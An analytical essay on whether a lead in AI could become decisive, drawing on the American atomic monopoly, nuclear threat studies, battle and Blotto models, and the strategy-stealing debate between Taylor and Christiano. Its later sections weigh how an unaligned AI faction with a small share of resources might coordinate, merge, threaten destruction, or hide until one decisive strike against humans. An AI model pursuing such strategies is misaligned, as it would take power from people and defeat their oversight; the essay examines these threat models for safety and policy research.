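AI may speed up some parts of research and not others. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, split evenly between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that process tenfold lowers the total to $55 million, but a second tenfold cut lowers it only to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. The first laboratory to automate its research would pull ahead quickly and then slow down, giving its rivals time to automate the same part.

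Computing power may be another bottleneck. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work, and 10% to the final training of its models. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a thousand extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Nobody has good data on how far extra researchers can replace experiments. If they mostly cannot, the lead will go to whoever has the most computing power, and automating research first will matter less.

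That would not make the race safe for small laboratories. A better model also brings in revenue, which buys chips for the next one, and Cunningham and colleagues say individual companies already benefit from this loop. The loop does not require automated research, and it favours companies that already have many customers.

New methods may also help large laboratories more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It found that algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over three years, that is a gain of almost 16 times for the largest laboratories and 3.4 times for small ones, so a small laboratory would fall further behind even if it copied every new method the day it appeared.

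## The American atomic monopoly and decisive military advantage

A company with the best AI model could use it to win customers, but a state might use it to disarm its rivals. The closest historical precedent for such a lead is the American atomic monopoly. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one.

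### How large the monopoly was

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists the arsenal year by year. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Weapons | Total power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
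| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |

The huge arsenals associated with the Cold War came in the 1950s, after the monopoly had ended. During the monopoly, the arsenal was small and few aircraft could deliver it. According to the history *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic weapons before mid-1948, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit the target.

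The Soviet Union also had the stronger army. In 1948 it had twice as many people under arms as the United States. In March 1949 the Western allies could muster about ten divisions against an attack in Europe, while the Soviets had at least 30 in Eastern Europe and about 135 more at home. American officials estimated that the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought it could do so in two.

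If war came, the United States planned to retreat from continental Europe and bomb Soviet industry with atomic weapons while building an army large enough to return. Its planners did not expect the bombing alone to win the war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a 1949 study of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. The study concluded that the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might also unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight.

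### What the monopoly bought

President Harry Truman wanted an international system to control atomic weapons. In June 1946 his delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an authority that could punish any country that broke a promise not to build them, and no country would have a veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months, with no inspections. Each plan required the other side to give up its position first, and neither was adopted.

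American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes a London reception in September 1945 at which Secretary of State James Byrnes jokingly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov joked back to show that the bomb would not win any concessions.

The United States got more from its ally Britain. During the war the two countries had agreed that neither would use atomic weapons without the other's consent, and that they would split the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo equally. In December 1947 Britain gave up its right to consent to American use of the bomb and its equal claim to the ore, in return for technical help with peaceful atomic energy.

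The Soviet Union held back in several places. It dropped its request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946, and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the Black Sea straits. The bomb may have contributed to this caution, but Stalin had other reasons for it. His country had just lost more than 20 million people in the war, and the American economy was several times the size of the Soviet one.

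### The Berlin blockade

In 1948 the Americans, British and French were turning their occupation zones in Germany into a new state, which Soviet leaders saw as a serious threat. In June, when the Western powers announced a new currency for their zones, the Soviet Union responded by cutting the roads, railways and waterways to the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Soviet leaders hoped the Western powers would either negotiate over Germany or leave the city.

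The monopoly had not prevented the Soviets from challenging the West directly, though they might have waited until they had a bomb of their own. But they kept the challenge limited. The Western powers supplied West Berlin by air, and Soviet officials went on helping to manage the air routes. The Soviets allowed some trade between West Berlin and the surrounding zone, and did not prepare for an immediate war. They lifted the blockade in May 1949, having obtained a meeting of foreign ministers but failed to stop the creation of West Germany.

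*The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that fear of the bomb helps explain why the Soviets accepted defeat. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that building a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". After the Soviet test, he remarked that if it had come a year or so later, the Americans might have tried theirs on the Soviet Union. The chapter acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when they made their decisions about Berlin, so the case rests on their general fears and cautious behavior.

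### Proposals to strike first

A state that expects to lose a monopoly has a reason to use it while it lasts. Some American officers and officials argued for preventive war, starting a war now to avoid a worse one later. Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended one in a secret memorandum of April 1948. A board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific advised in 1947 that the country should be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew Truman's attention to the board's advice but told him the decision was political.

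The most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended it in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him. In August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks preventive war never became policy partly because Americans believed their country should not strike first and partly because nobody could say what would justify it. Historians disagree about how close it came to being adopted. The strategist Bernard Brodie described its supporters as a small but earnest minority. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars realise, although two of the three scholars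 who discussed his work for the review forum H-Diplo/ISSF found him a bit too enthusiastic about this.

Moral reluctance was probably not the only obstacle. While the United States alone had atomic weapons, it had too few to win a war quickly. By the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had begun to build its own. To make the monopoly permanent, the Americans would have had to stop the Soviet programme, which Stalin had made a priority in 1945 and supported with wartime spying. They also did not know how much time they had. According to American Foreign Relations, the Soviet test came fifteen years earlier than Washington expected, but estimates varied. General Albert Wedemeyer, a senior army planner, was warning in January 1947 of a Soviet bomb within a few years.

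### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists have also looked for a pattern across many disputes. They distinguish deterrence, which aims to stop a rival from acting, from compellence, which aims to make a rival give something up or undo an action. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, collected more than 200 military compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. If nuclear weapons gave their owners general power over other countries, nuclear states should have got their way more often than other states.

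*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the pair's later book, gives the results for 210 threats. Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target had the lowest success rate, at 16%.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to conquest, because a bomb can destroy a city but cannot occupy territory, and that using one to punish an opponent over a minor dispute would seriously harm the attacker's own interests. A target may therefore doubt that a nuclear threat is serious.

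The sample is too small to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Nuclear states succeeded only 10 times, which implies about 50 threats. A true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 33% would fit the data, and the upper end matches the rate for other states. The study is better evidence against a large advantage than for a disadvantage.

In the same journal issue, Matthew Kroenig reported that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to prevail in a crisis. CNAS (2014), an American think tank, describes the two articles as among the most widely discussed of their kind. In a post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, Kroenig wrote that his finding held among all states and among nuclear states alone. Both results can be right, because Kroenig counted who prevailed in a crisis rather than whether a demand succeeded. A nuclear state that keeps what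 it already has counts as a winner in his data, but may not count as having successfully compelled another state in Sechser and Fuhrmann's.

Success rates can also hide bargaining power, as another post on Duck of Minerva points out, because strong states may demand more. Suppose a strong state demands 90% of a disputed territory and a weak one demands 30%, and each succeeds half the time. The strong state gains three times as much on average.

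Another difficulty is that states rarely make nuclear threats openly. Many scholars believe that nuclear weapons influence disputes without anyone mentioning them, so *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, tests whether owning them helps even when the threat is unspoken. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley makes a criticism that would apply to any such test. Ambitious states, and states in dangerous places, are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so their record in disputes may reflect their situation as much as their arsenals. Beardsley also questions how researchers decide which state started a dispute, for example in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

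Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, which they consider uncommon but not negligible. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they distinguish crises that build up gradually from threats that take the target by surprise. In a gradual crisis, a state that expects to lose can back out early, so the crises that continue involve well-matched opponents and could go either way. A surprised target has had no such chance, so a state with a large nuclear advantage should do better. Their later article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, makes the same distinction. If they are right, a sudden and secret lead would be more useful for coercion than one that everybody had watched grow.

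### Why armies reward size

An army that loses may be destroyed, whereas lobbyists and laboratories can lose a contest and keep most of what they own. Frederick Lanchester's square law describes how a small advantage in numbers grows during a battle.

Suppose every soldier can fire at any enemy, and each removes enemies at the same steady rate, k. If one side has A soldiers and the other has B, then at any moment

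A falls by kB, and B falls by kA.

A² therefore falls at a rate of 2A × kB, and B² falls at a rate of 2B × kA. These rates are equal, so A² − B² stays the same throughout the battle. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side has √(A² − B²) survivors, where A and B are the starting numbers.

Under Lanchester's square law, if 3,000 soldiers fight 2,000 equally good ones to the end, the larger side has √(9,000,000 − 4,000,000), or about 2,240, left. It loses about 760 soldiers and destroys all 2,000 of its opponent's. The larger side loses soldiers more slowly from the start, so its lead grows as the battle goes on. A far smaller rival can do almost no harm. When 990 soldiers fight 10, the larger side loses about a twentieth of one soldier.

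Better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, but they have to be much better. Under the law, fighting strength is effectiveness times the square of the number of soldiers, so each of the 2,000 would need to be 2.25 times as effective to match the 3,000. If a side had 1% of all the soldiers, each of them would need to be 9,801 times as effective as an enemy soldier.

The law fails where soldiers cannot all fight at once. If the armies meet in a narrow pass and fight one against one, both sides lose soldiers at the same rate, and 3,000 beat 2,000 with 1,000 left. A smaller army can also beat a larger one by fighting it one part at a time. If the 3,000 arrive in three groups of 1,000, the 2,000 can defeat each group in turn and have 1,000 left. These are among the reasons Hirshleifer reserved such formulas for idealised battles.

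### Many battlefields at once

Most conflicts have several fronts, and each side has to decide where to send its forces. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) describes the standard model, which goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel. Two players each divide a fixed total force among n battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and a player's payoff is the proportion of battlefields it wins.

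*The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) works out the payoffs for sides of unequal strength. If the weaker side's budget is a fraction q of the stronger side's, and there are enough battlefields, the weaker side wins a fraction q/2 of them. A side with half its rival's budget therefore wins a quarter of the battlefields.

The weaker side abandons half the battlefields at random and concentrates on the others, where it is then as strong as its rival on average and wins half the time. The stronger side cannot exploit this because it does not know which battlefields are empty. The weaker bidder in the all-pay contest stayed out part of the time for a similar reason.

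A side with half its rival's budget has a third of all the resources but wins only a quarter of the battlefields. Very weak sides win about half their share at best. According to Roberson (2010), *Errata*, the formula q/2 also applies only when there are more than 2/q battlefields, which means more than four in this example. With fewer, the weaker side wins less, and if its budget is no more than 1/n of its rival's, it wins nothing, because the stronger side can match its entire force on every battlefield at once.

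The table applies these results to a side with 1% of the resources against a rival with 99%.

| Number of battlefields | Share that the 1% side wins |
|---|---|
| 50 | None |
| 100 | 0.02% |
| 150 | 0.45% |
| 200 or more | 0.5% |

A small holder therefore gains from spreading the contest over more battlefields, as the firm with a tenth of the research did by entering many patent races. But the small firm could win its full share of patents on average, because each of its experiments had some chance of success however much its rivals spent. In a Blotto game, the side with the smaller force on a battlefield never wins it, so the weaker side has to guess where its rival has placed few or no forces.

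### How a small arsenal can deter a large state

Nuclear weapons can reverse this pattern. A state deciding whether to attack a nuclear rival has to consider how much damage the rival could do in return. That depends on how many of the rival's weapons would survive the attack, not on which side has more. A few surviving weapons may be enough to deter the attack.

Suppose a small state has 20 weapons, and each independently has a 10% chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance that at least one survives is about 88%. With five weapons the chance is about 41%, and with a hundred at least one is almost certain to survive. If the attacker would gain 10 from the attack but lose 1,000 from a single retaliatory strike, a 1% chance of retaliation would cancel the expected gain. Having fifty times as many weapons as the small state would change this calculation only by making the attacker's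 first strike more thorough.

France's nuclear policy has long rested on this reasoning. France has roughly 300 warheads and Russia has several thousand, but French leaders hold that the damage France could inflict outweighs anything an attacker might gain. Under Lanchester's law, a state with 1% of its rival's resources would almost certainly lose its territory in a conventional war, but with a small nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack, it has a good chance of keeping all of it.

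The Korean War gives an early hint of this effect. In late 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union had at most a handful. American Foreign Relations lists several reasons why Truman did not use the bomb in Korea. One was that Soviet-supplied atomic weapons might strike Pusan or other South Korean cities in retaliation. Others were British disapproval, the need to save the bombs for a war in Europe, and the fear that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening.

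The protection nuclear weapons give covers only what a state already has and would fight to keep, since threats to take something new seem to work poorly. It also depends on the weapons surviving, and they could all fail together if an enemy found a way to track every submarine or to disable the system that passes on the order to fire.

### The case that AI could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the current sense of the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as an advantage, in technology and other respects, large enough for complete world domination. This is a much higher standard than winning a war. By 1949 the United States had been the only atomic power for four years, and it still could not keep the Soviets out of Berlin's affairs.

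Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes years, several projects are likely to be at a similar stage, and none will have a decisive lead. If it takes days or weeks, the first project may finish before the second begins. He also considered why the Americans had not turned their atomic monopoly into lasting control. Human governments care about costs, moral limits and the risk of being wrong, and they have trouble agreeing among themselves. He thought an AI pursuing its own goals might not be held back in these ways.

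Later versions of the claim focus on states. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared a country with far better AI to the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991, which had technology decades ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in about a hundred hours. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate committee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a system extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million excellent programmers at the touch of a button.

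Even if a laboratory's lead in AI grows by itself, a state still has to turn that lead into power over other states. Software might make this quick, but better drones and missiles need factories, and production can be slow. The United States went from 2 atomic weapons to 13 in the first two years of its monopoly. Someone who believes AI would give a state a decisive advantage has to argue either that AI would also speed up production or that attacks on computers alone would be enough.

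### Rivals who copy, sabotage or retaliate

The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly after four years by copying the bomb. A rival can copy advances in AI too, and if it is only months behind, the leader may have less time to act than Truman had.

Nuclear weapons give a rival another way to resist domination. Suppose AI lets an attacker find and destroy each of a rival's 300 weapons with 99% reliability, far beyond anything a state could count on today. Three weapons would survive on average, and the chance that none survives would be only about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.98% reliability per weapon. To dominate a nuclear state by force, a leader therefore needs a way to defeat the whole arsenal at once, such as control over the computers that pass on orders.

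A nuclear arsenal could help a country keep its borders, but it would not stop the leader's economy from growing many times faster than everyone else's. The country could still end up with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth.

A third answer is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a balance it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States already have ways to disrupt a rival's AI projects, including cyberattacks. A state that sees a rival approaching a monopoly on advanced AI has a strong reason to use them, so each side knows that a bid for dominance will probably fail. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, as writers on nuclear deterrence did in the Cold War, and is not calling for attacks. It contrasts this view with calls to race for a strategic monopoly.

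*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this kind of deterrence as one of several promising alternatives to racing, but finds weaknesses in it. Sabotage would probably only delay AI development, and it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to attack by cyber means, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Unlike a race, though, mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

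Sabotage also requires knowing what the rival is doing. The Americans misjudged Soviet progress towards a bomb, and an AI project may be harder to track than a nuclear one, because the chips that train an advanced model also run ordinary services. A state unsure of its rival's progress might attack too early, or too late to matter.

### What RAND and others have advised

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition between the United States and China as a game. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation gives both countries the fastest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Later versions add wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first.

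Repeated interaction can make cooperation possible. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If the victim would retaliate in every later round, a state that sabotages gains 1 now but loses 2 in each of those rounds. Cooperation is then worthwhile if each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. A decisive strategic advantage removes this incentive, because the winner never has to face the loser again.

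Belief in such an advantage can therefore make a race more dangerous even if the belief is wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on the day after AGI arrived. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting edge recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The exercises did not test whether a first-mover advantage exists. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers commissioned with RAND, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify.

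Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, would endanger American security. Their alternative draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A nuclear force that can "ride out" an attack survives the first strike and can still respond, which removes most of the reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry similarly resilient, so that rivals gain little by attacking it and the United States has less reason to hurry.

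## What rank-order payoffs do to the strategy-stealing assumption

An industry that can survive an attack protects what it has without copying its attacker, whereas the strategy-stealing assumption relies on copying. It holds that if AI systems with other goals have a small part of the world's resources, everyone else can keep most of the influence by doing what those systems do. The argument for it comes from two theorems by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. Neither requires payoffs to be proportional to resources, so both also apply to winner-take-all contests.

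### Taylor's two theorems

In Taylor's setting, players choose their actions at the same time, and the rules divide a fixed total among them. No player's share can be negative. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on the actions and not on who took them. The outcome may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. Players can form coalitions, whose members plan together and can coordinate their random choices. If each player stands for one unit of resources, such as a chip, then 30 players out of 100 hold 30% of the resources.

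The first theorem shows that a minority can't count on any minimum share. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number split the prize equally. Sixty of them form a coalition, secretly draw a number and all name it. An outsider gets a share only by guessing that number, so the other 40 can expect less than a thousandth of the prize in total. With more numbers to choose from, they can expect even less.

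The coalition has to keep its number secret, though, because if someone leaks it, the other 40 players can name it too, and every player gets 1%. Taylor thought it would be easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse.

The second theorem guarantees majorities a minimum share of the total. For any whole number k of at least 2, a coalition that has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows how its opponents choose their actions can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

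Suppose a coalition of 70 players faces 30 opponents. The coalition forms two groups of 30, and each chooses its actions by the same procedure as the opponents, with its own random draws. By symmetry, all three groups of 30 have the same average share, so the opponents average at most a third. The coalition averages at least two thirds, including whatever its ten remaining players win.

| Coalition's part of the resources | Copies of its rival it can form | Share it can secure on average |
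|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 99% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 70% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% |
| Under 50% | None | None |

The members of each copy have to work together as effectively as the rival's members do, though the copies don't have to coordinate with one another.

In some games, a coalition with 60% of the players can't get more than half the money. A commenter on Taylor's result showed this with an example that another reader simplified. Five players each put a dollar in a pot and pick red or blue, and the players who picked the less popular color split the pot. Two partners pick different colors. If the other three all pick the same color, the partner who picked the other color wins the whole $5. If the three split two and one, the less popular color has one partner and one of the three, who get $2.50 each. So the three get at most half the money, even if they see the partners' choices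 first.

The same construction works for other sizes, so Taylor's figures are the best possible guarantees. The loss comes from leftover players who can't form another full copy of the rival, and it is small when the rival is small. For example, a coalition with 97% of the players can secure 32/33 of the total, or about 96.97%.

### How Christiano uses the theorem

Paul Christiano's 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption* applies the second theorem to a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources. Humans can act as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, humans should end up with 99% of the influence.

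The real world isn't a symmetric game, so what a group should do depends on where it is and what it already has. An action would therefore have to mean something like "a method for turning one's circumstances into influence", and Taylor thought it unclear how anyone could copy that. Copying by watching would also be useless in a race, because the follower might see the winning move only after it had lost. Christiano replied to a similar worry that an aligned AI would find its strategy by whatever procedure its rival had used, without needing to watch the rival.

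He concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while looking for the ways it fails. He also saw that copying sometimes works in only one direction. Someone who prefers to work with people who share their values gains more when such people are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse.

Christiano hoped that humans would get at least 99% "in expectation", or on average. If one contest decides the whole future and only the winner gets anything, each of the hundred groups has a 1% chance of winning. The 99 human groups together have a 99% chance, so the humans' average share is 99%, but their actual share is either everything or nothing.

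A single human group has a 99% chance of ending with nothing, as in the raffle. The 99% figure for humans as a whole counts a win by any human group as a win for all of them. That seems fair if the winner would treat the losers well or wants roughly what they want. It is much less comforting to a group that one of the other 98 wants to get rid of. If influence came in thousands of separate pieces, as Bitcoin's rewards do, each group could expect to finish close to 1%, and the average would be close to what each group actually got.

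### Small handicaps in a decisive contest

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several would make human groups less effective than an AI of the same size. One is that people care about things other than long-run influence. If the AI spends all its resources on influence and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, he wrote, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regarded this as a one-time advantage that the majority might reverse, for example by taxing savers.

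That estimate is about right when r, the decisiveness of the contest, is 1. The table shows the AI's chance of winning at other values of r, calculated with the ratio form.

| What an AI with 1% of the resources faces | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 equally effective human groups | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 99 human groups, each 10% less effective | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 99 human groups, each spending a tenth | 9.2% | 50% | Almost 100% |
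| All humans as one group, spending a tenth | 9.2% | 1.0% | Almost 0 |

When groups are unequal, a highly decisive contest can turn a moderate handicap into almost certain defeat. Thrifty humans would lose such a contest if they were split into 99 groups, but would win it if they competed as a single group.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, commented on Christiano's post that an AI that defers to its user may also be handicapped by the user's mistakes. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. You may know that it is gaining better positions, but you can't do much about it unless you let an AI of your own make every decision. Christiano replied that the user could ask for something as broad as influence to use later and leave the methods to the AI. This removes most of the handicap if people are willing to give such instructions and the AI carries them out as intended.

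### Lotteries

Christiano's ninth reason the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, which he credited to Dai, is that some actors may find it easier than others to work together. An AI's goals may be easier to write down than a person's, so several AIs could agree on an explicit compromise between their goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggested that they might even merge. AIs with 1% of the resources could then form one efficient coalition, while humans with the other 99% could not form 99 coalitions that worked as well.

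Christiano thought the problem was probably not a big one, because people who want flexible influence have fairly good ways to cooperate. He first suggested a lottery that concentrates influence in one winner. People can also hold the lottery later, after pooling their resources, taking time to become wiser, and bargaining over what to do with the future while no one knows who will win.

A fair lottery preserves average shares. If the 99 human groups draw lots and the winner uses all their resources against the AI, that group beats it 99.99% of the time at r = 2. Each group's chance of ending up with everything is just over 1%, slightly better than if it had competed alone, but 98 of the 99 groups will lose the draw.

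How much a group loses by getting a 1% chance of everything instead of a guaranteed 1% depends on what it wants. Suppose value rises with the square root of its share, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much to it. If owning everything is worth 1, a guaranteed 1% is worth 0.1, and a 1% chance of everything is worth 0.01, the same as a guaranteed 0.01%. A group that needs some minimum to survive would have a 99% chance of dying out with only the 1% chance.

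An AI that values the billionth paperclip as much as the first loses nothing on average by taking a fair gamble. Humans who copied it would keep the same resources on average but lose most of what those resources are worth to them.

The bargaining stage could soften the result. A hundred equal groups might agree in advance that the winner must leave each loser 0.1% of the total, which would still give the winner about 90%. With the same square-root values, each group's expected utility before the draw would be about 0.04, four times that of the bare lottery but less than half that of a guaranteed 1%. The agreement helps only if the winner keeps it after gaining control of almost everything.

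### Dividing the gains

Christiano's second suggestion was for a coalition to divide its winnings fairly and let the members negotiate over how to use them. They could also vote to overrule certain uses, or rely on trusted parties. He expected these arrangements to work much better among people who had similar preferences or at least some trust in one another. Mining pools divide their winnings in this way, which gives small holders a steadier outcome than a lottery does.

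Pooling also needs someone to enforce the split. Suppose three equal holders compete at r = 2, so each has a 33% chance of winning. If two of them pool their resources in one person's hands, the pair wins 80% of the time, and a fair split would give each an expected 40% of the prize. Without enforcement, the partner holding the resources can keep the entire prize. The other partner will expect this and refuse to pool, so both stay at 33%. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind found that forming an alliance in games like this is a social dilemma, in which each ally is tempted to gain at the other's expense. Their learning programs needed a way to make binding contracts before they would form alliances and keep to them.

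People who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce agreements themselves. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) models how promises of future rewards and threats of punishment can deter groups from breaking an arrangement. For example, a mining pool that cheats its members will lose them. But a decisive strategic advantage ends these repeated dealings, so a promise to share the entire future afterward is worth very little.

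Sometimes the lack of enforceable agreements protects the weak. If three holders have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker partner would then be alone with someone stronger. Since it can't trust that partner to spare it, it refuses to join the attack, and all three survive. A contract that the two partners could rely on would remove the third holder's protection.

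Dai doubted Christiano's optimism about cooperation in general. He wrote that coordination could turn out to be hard, even in the long run, but he was unsure either way.

### When a majority can stop a minority

Christiano's last reply was that a large majority doesn't have to copy anyone, because it can stop a minority from doing harm. In the ratio form with r = 2, a united 99% loses to the remaining 1% only about once in 10,000 contests. Taylor's first theorem also supports this reply, since a majority can shut out a minority almost completely in some games. Rank-order payoffs are therefore very bad for a small misaligned AI faction that faces united humans, and the humans are safer when the contest is more decisive.

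The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans who control 99% of the resources and have solved alignment will probably keep at least that much, provided they "aren't infighting". He was less sure how the world would reach that position. If people fail to solve alignment and use unaligned AI anyway, he expected the unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources.

Even without infighting, each group has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose people could cut the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point by spending 0.05% of the world's resources. This is worthwhile for humanity as a whole, since it saves about 1% of those resources on average. But a group that holds 1% of the world's resources saves only 0.01% of them for itself, a fifth of the amount spent, so it has no selfish reason to pay for it. Lukas Finnveden argued in a comment on Christiano's post that small groups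 gain as much as large ones from public goods such as a lower risk of extinction, but have less reason to contribute, so they may end up with more than their share.

The minority may also be able to threaten enough harm to deter the majority from stopping it. Christiano's example is a world where 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority cannot copy this threat if it cares about the world. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal. A state with a few surviving nuclear weapons relies on a milder version of the same threat to keep what it has.

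Finally, if a hostile faction stayed hidden until it was ready for one decisive strike, the human majority would not know to resist it beforehand, and copying the strike afterwards would be pointless. The humans would need to find the faction early or have defences that work against an attacker they have not identified.

### A scattered majority

In Taylor's number-naming game, five players who agree on a number can beat ninety-five who each pick at random from 1,000. The five almost always have the most popular number, and they can expect more than 98% of the prize. The ninety-five could easily win by agreeing on a number of their own, but they would have to do so before the game starts.

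The ratio form gives similar results. Suppose a bloc with 10% of the resources competes at r = 2 against people who hold the other 90%.

| How the other 90% is organised | The bloc's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 900 separate holders with 0.1% each | 92% |
| Ten groups with 9% each | 11% |
| One group with 90% | 1.2% |

At r = 1, the bloc would win 10% of the time in every row. At r = 2, the scattered majority loses nearly every time, although it has nine times as much as the bloc. The majority can protect itself without uniting completely. If it forms ten groups of 9%, each nearly the size of the bloc, the bloc's chance of winning falls close to its share. Taylor's second theorem likewise requires a majority to form groups as large as its rival, each acting as one.

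Christiano's argument therefore depends on how the 99% is organised. It holds against an AI with 1% if the 99% is split among ninety-nine groups, but not if it is split among a billion households, unless r is close to 1 or the households can join together.

### If every AI is loyal

Suppose engineers solve the alignment problem completely, so that every person has an AI that faithfully serves them. Eight billion people hold equal parts of 99% of the world's resources, and one company holds the other 1%. Everyone's AI is equally capable and equally loyal. In the ratio form, the company's chance of winning a single decisive contest would be:

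| Decisiveness | The company's chance |
|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1% |
| r = 1.1 | 6% |
| r = 1.5 | 99% |
| r = 2 | Almost 100% |

Almost everybody loses, even though each person's AI does its best. With this many tiny holders, the outcome is extremely sensitive to r, because the company is 80 million times as large as any individual. These numbers come from assuming a single contest for everything and no cooperation, so they show the direction of the problem but probably exaggerate its size.

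Loyal AI might make contests more decisive. Large companies lose efficiency because employees have their own interests and are hard to coordinate, which limits how large they can grow. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai pointed out that many copies of an AI loyal to one person would not have this problem. That person could profitably run a much larger part of the economy than any company does now. A person who can afford only one copy would gain very little from this.

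The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a wider version of the worry, in which people lose influence without any AI seizing power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits rather than wages has less reason to care whether its citizens have a say. The paper concludes that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent this.

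In a follow-up post, co-author Raymond Douglas listed the objections he had heard most often. The first was that people could use strategy-stealing to keep pace with AIs, much as an investor keeps pace with the market by buying an index fund. This is a good answer to rank-order payoffs. Someone who owns a millionth of every company gets a millionth of the profits whichever company wins, so the investor's payoff is proportional to their share even if the contest between companies is winner-take-all.

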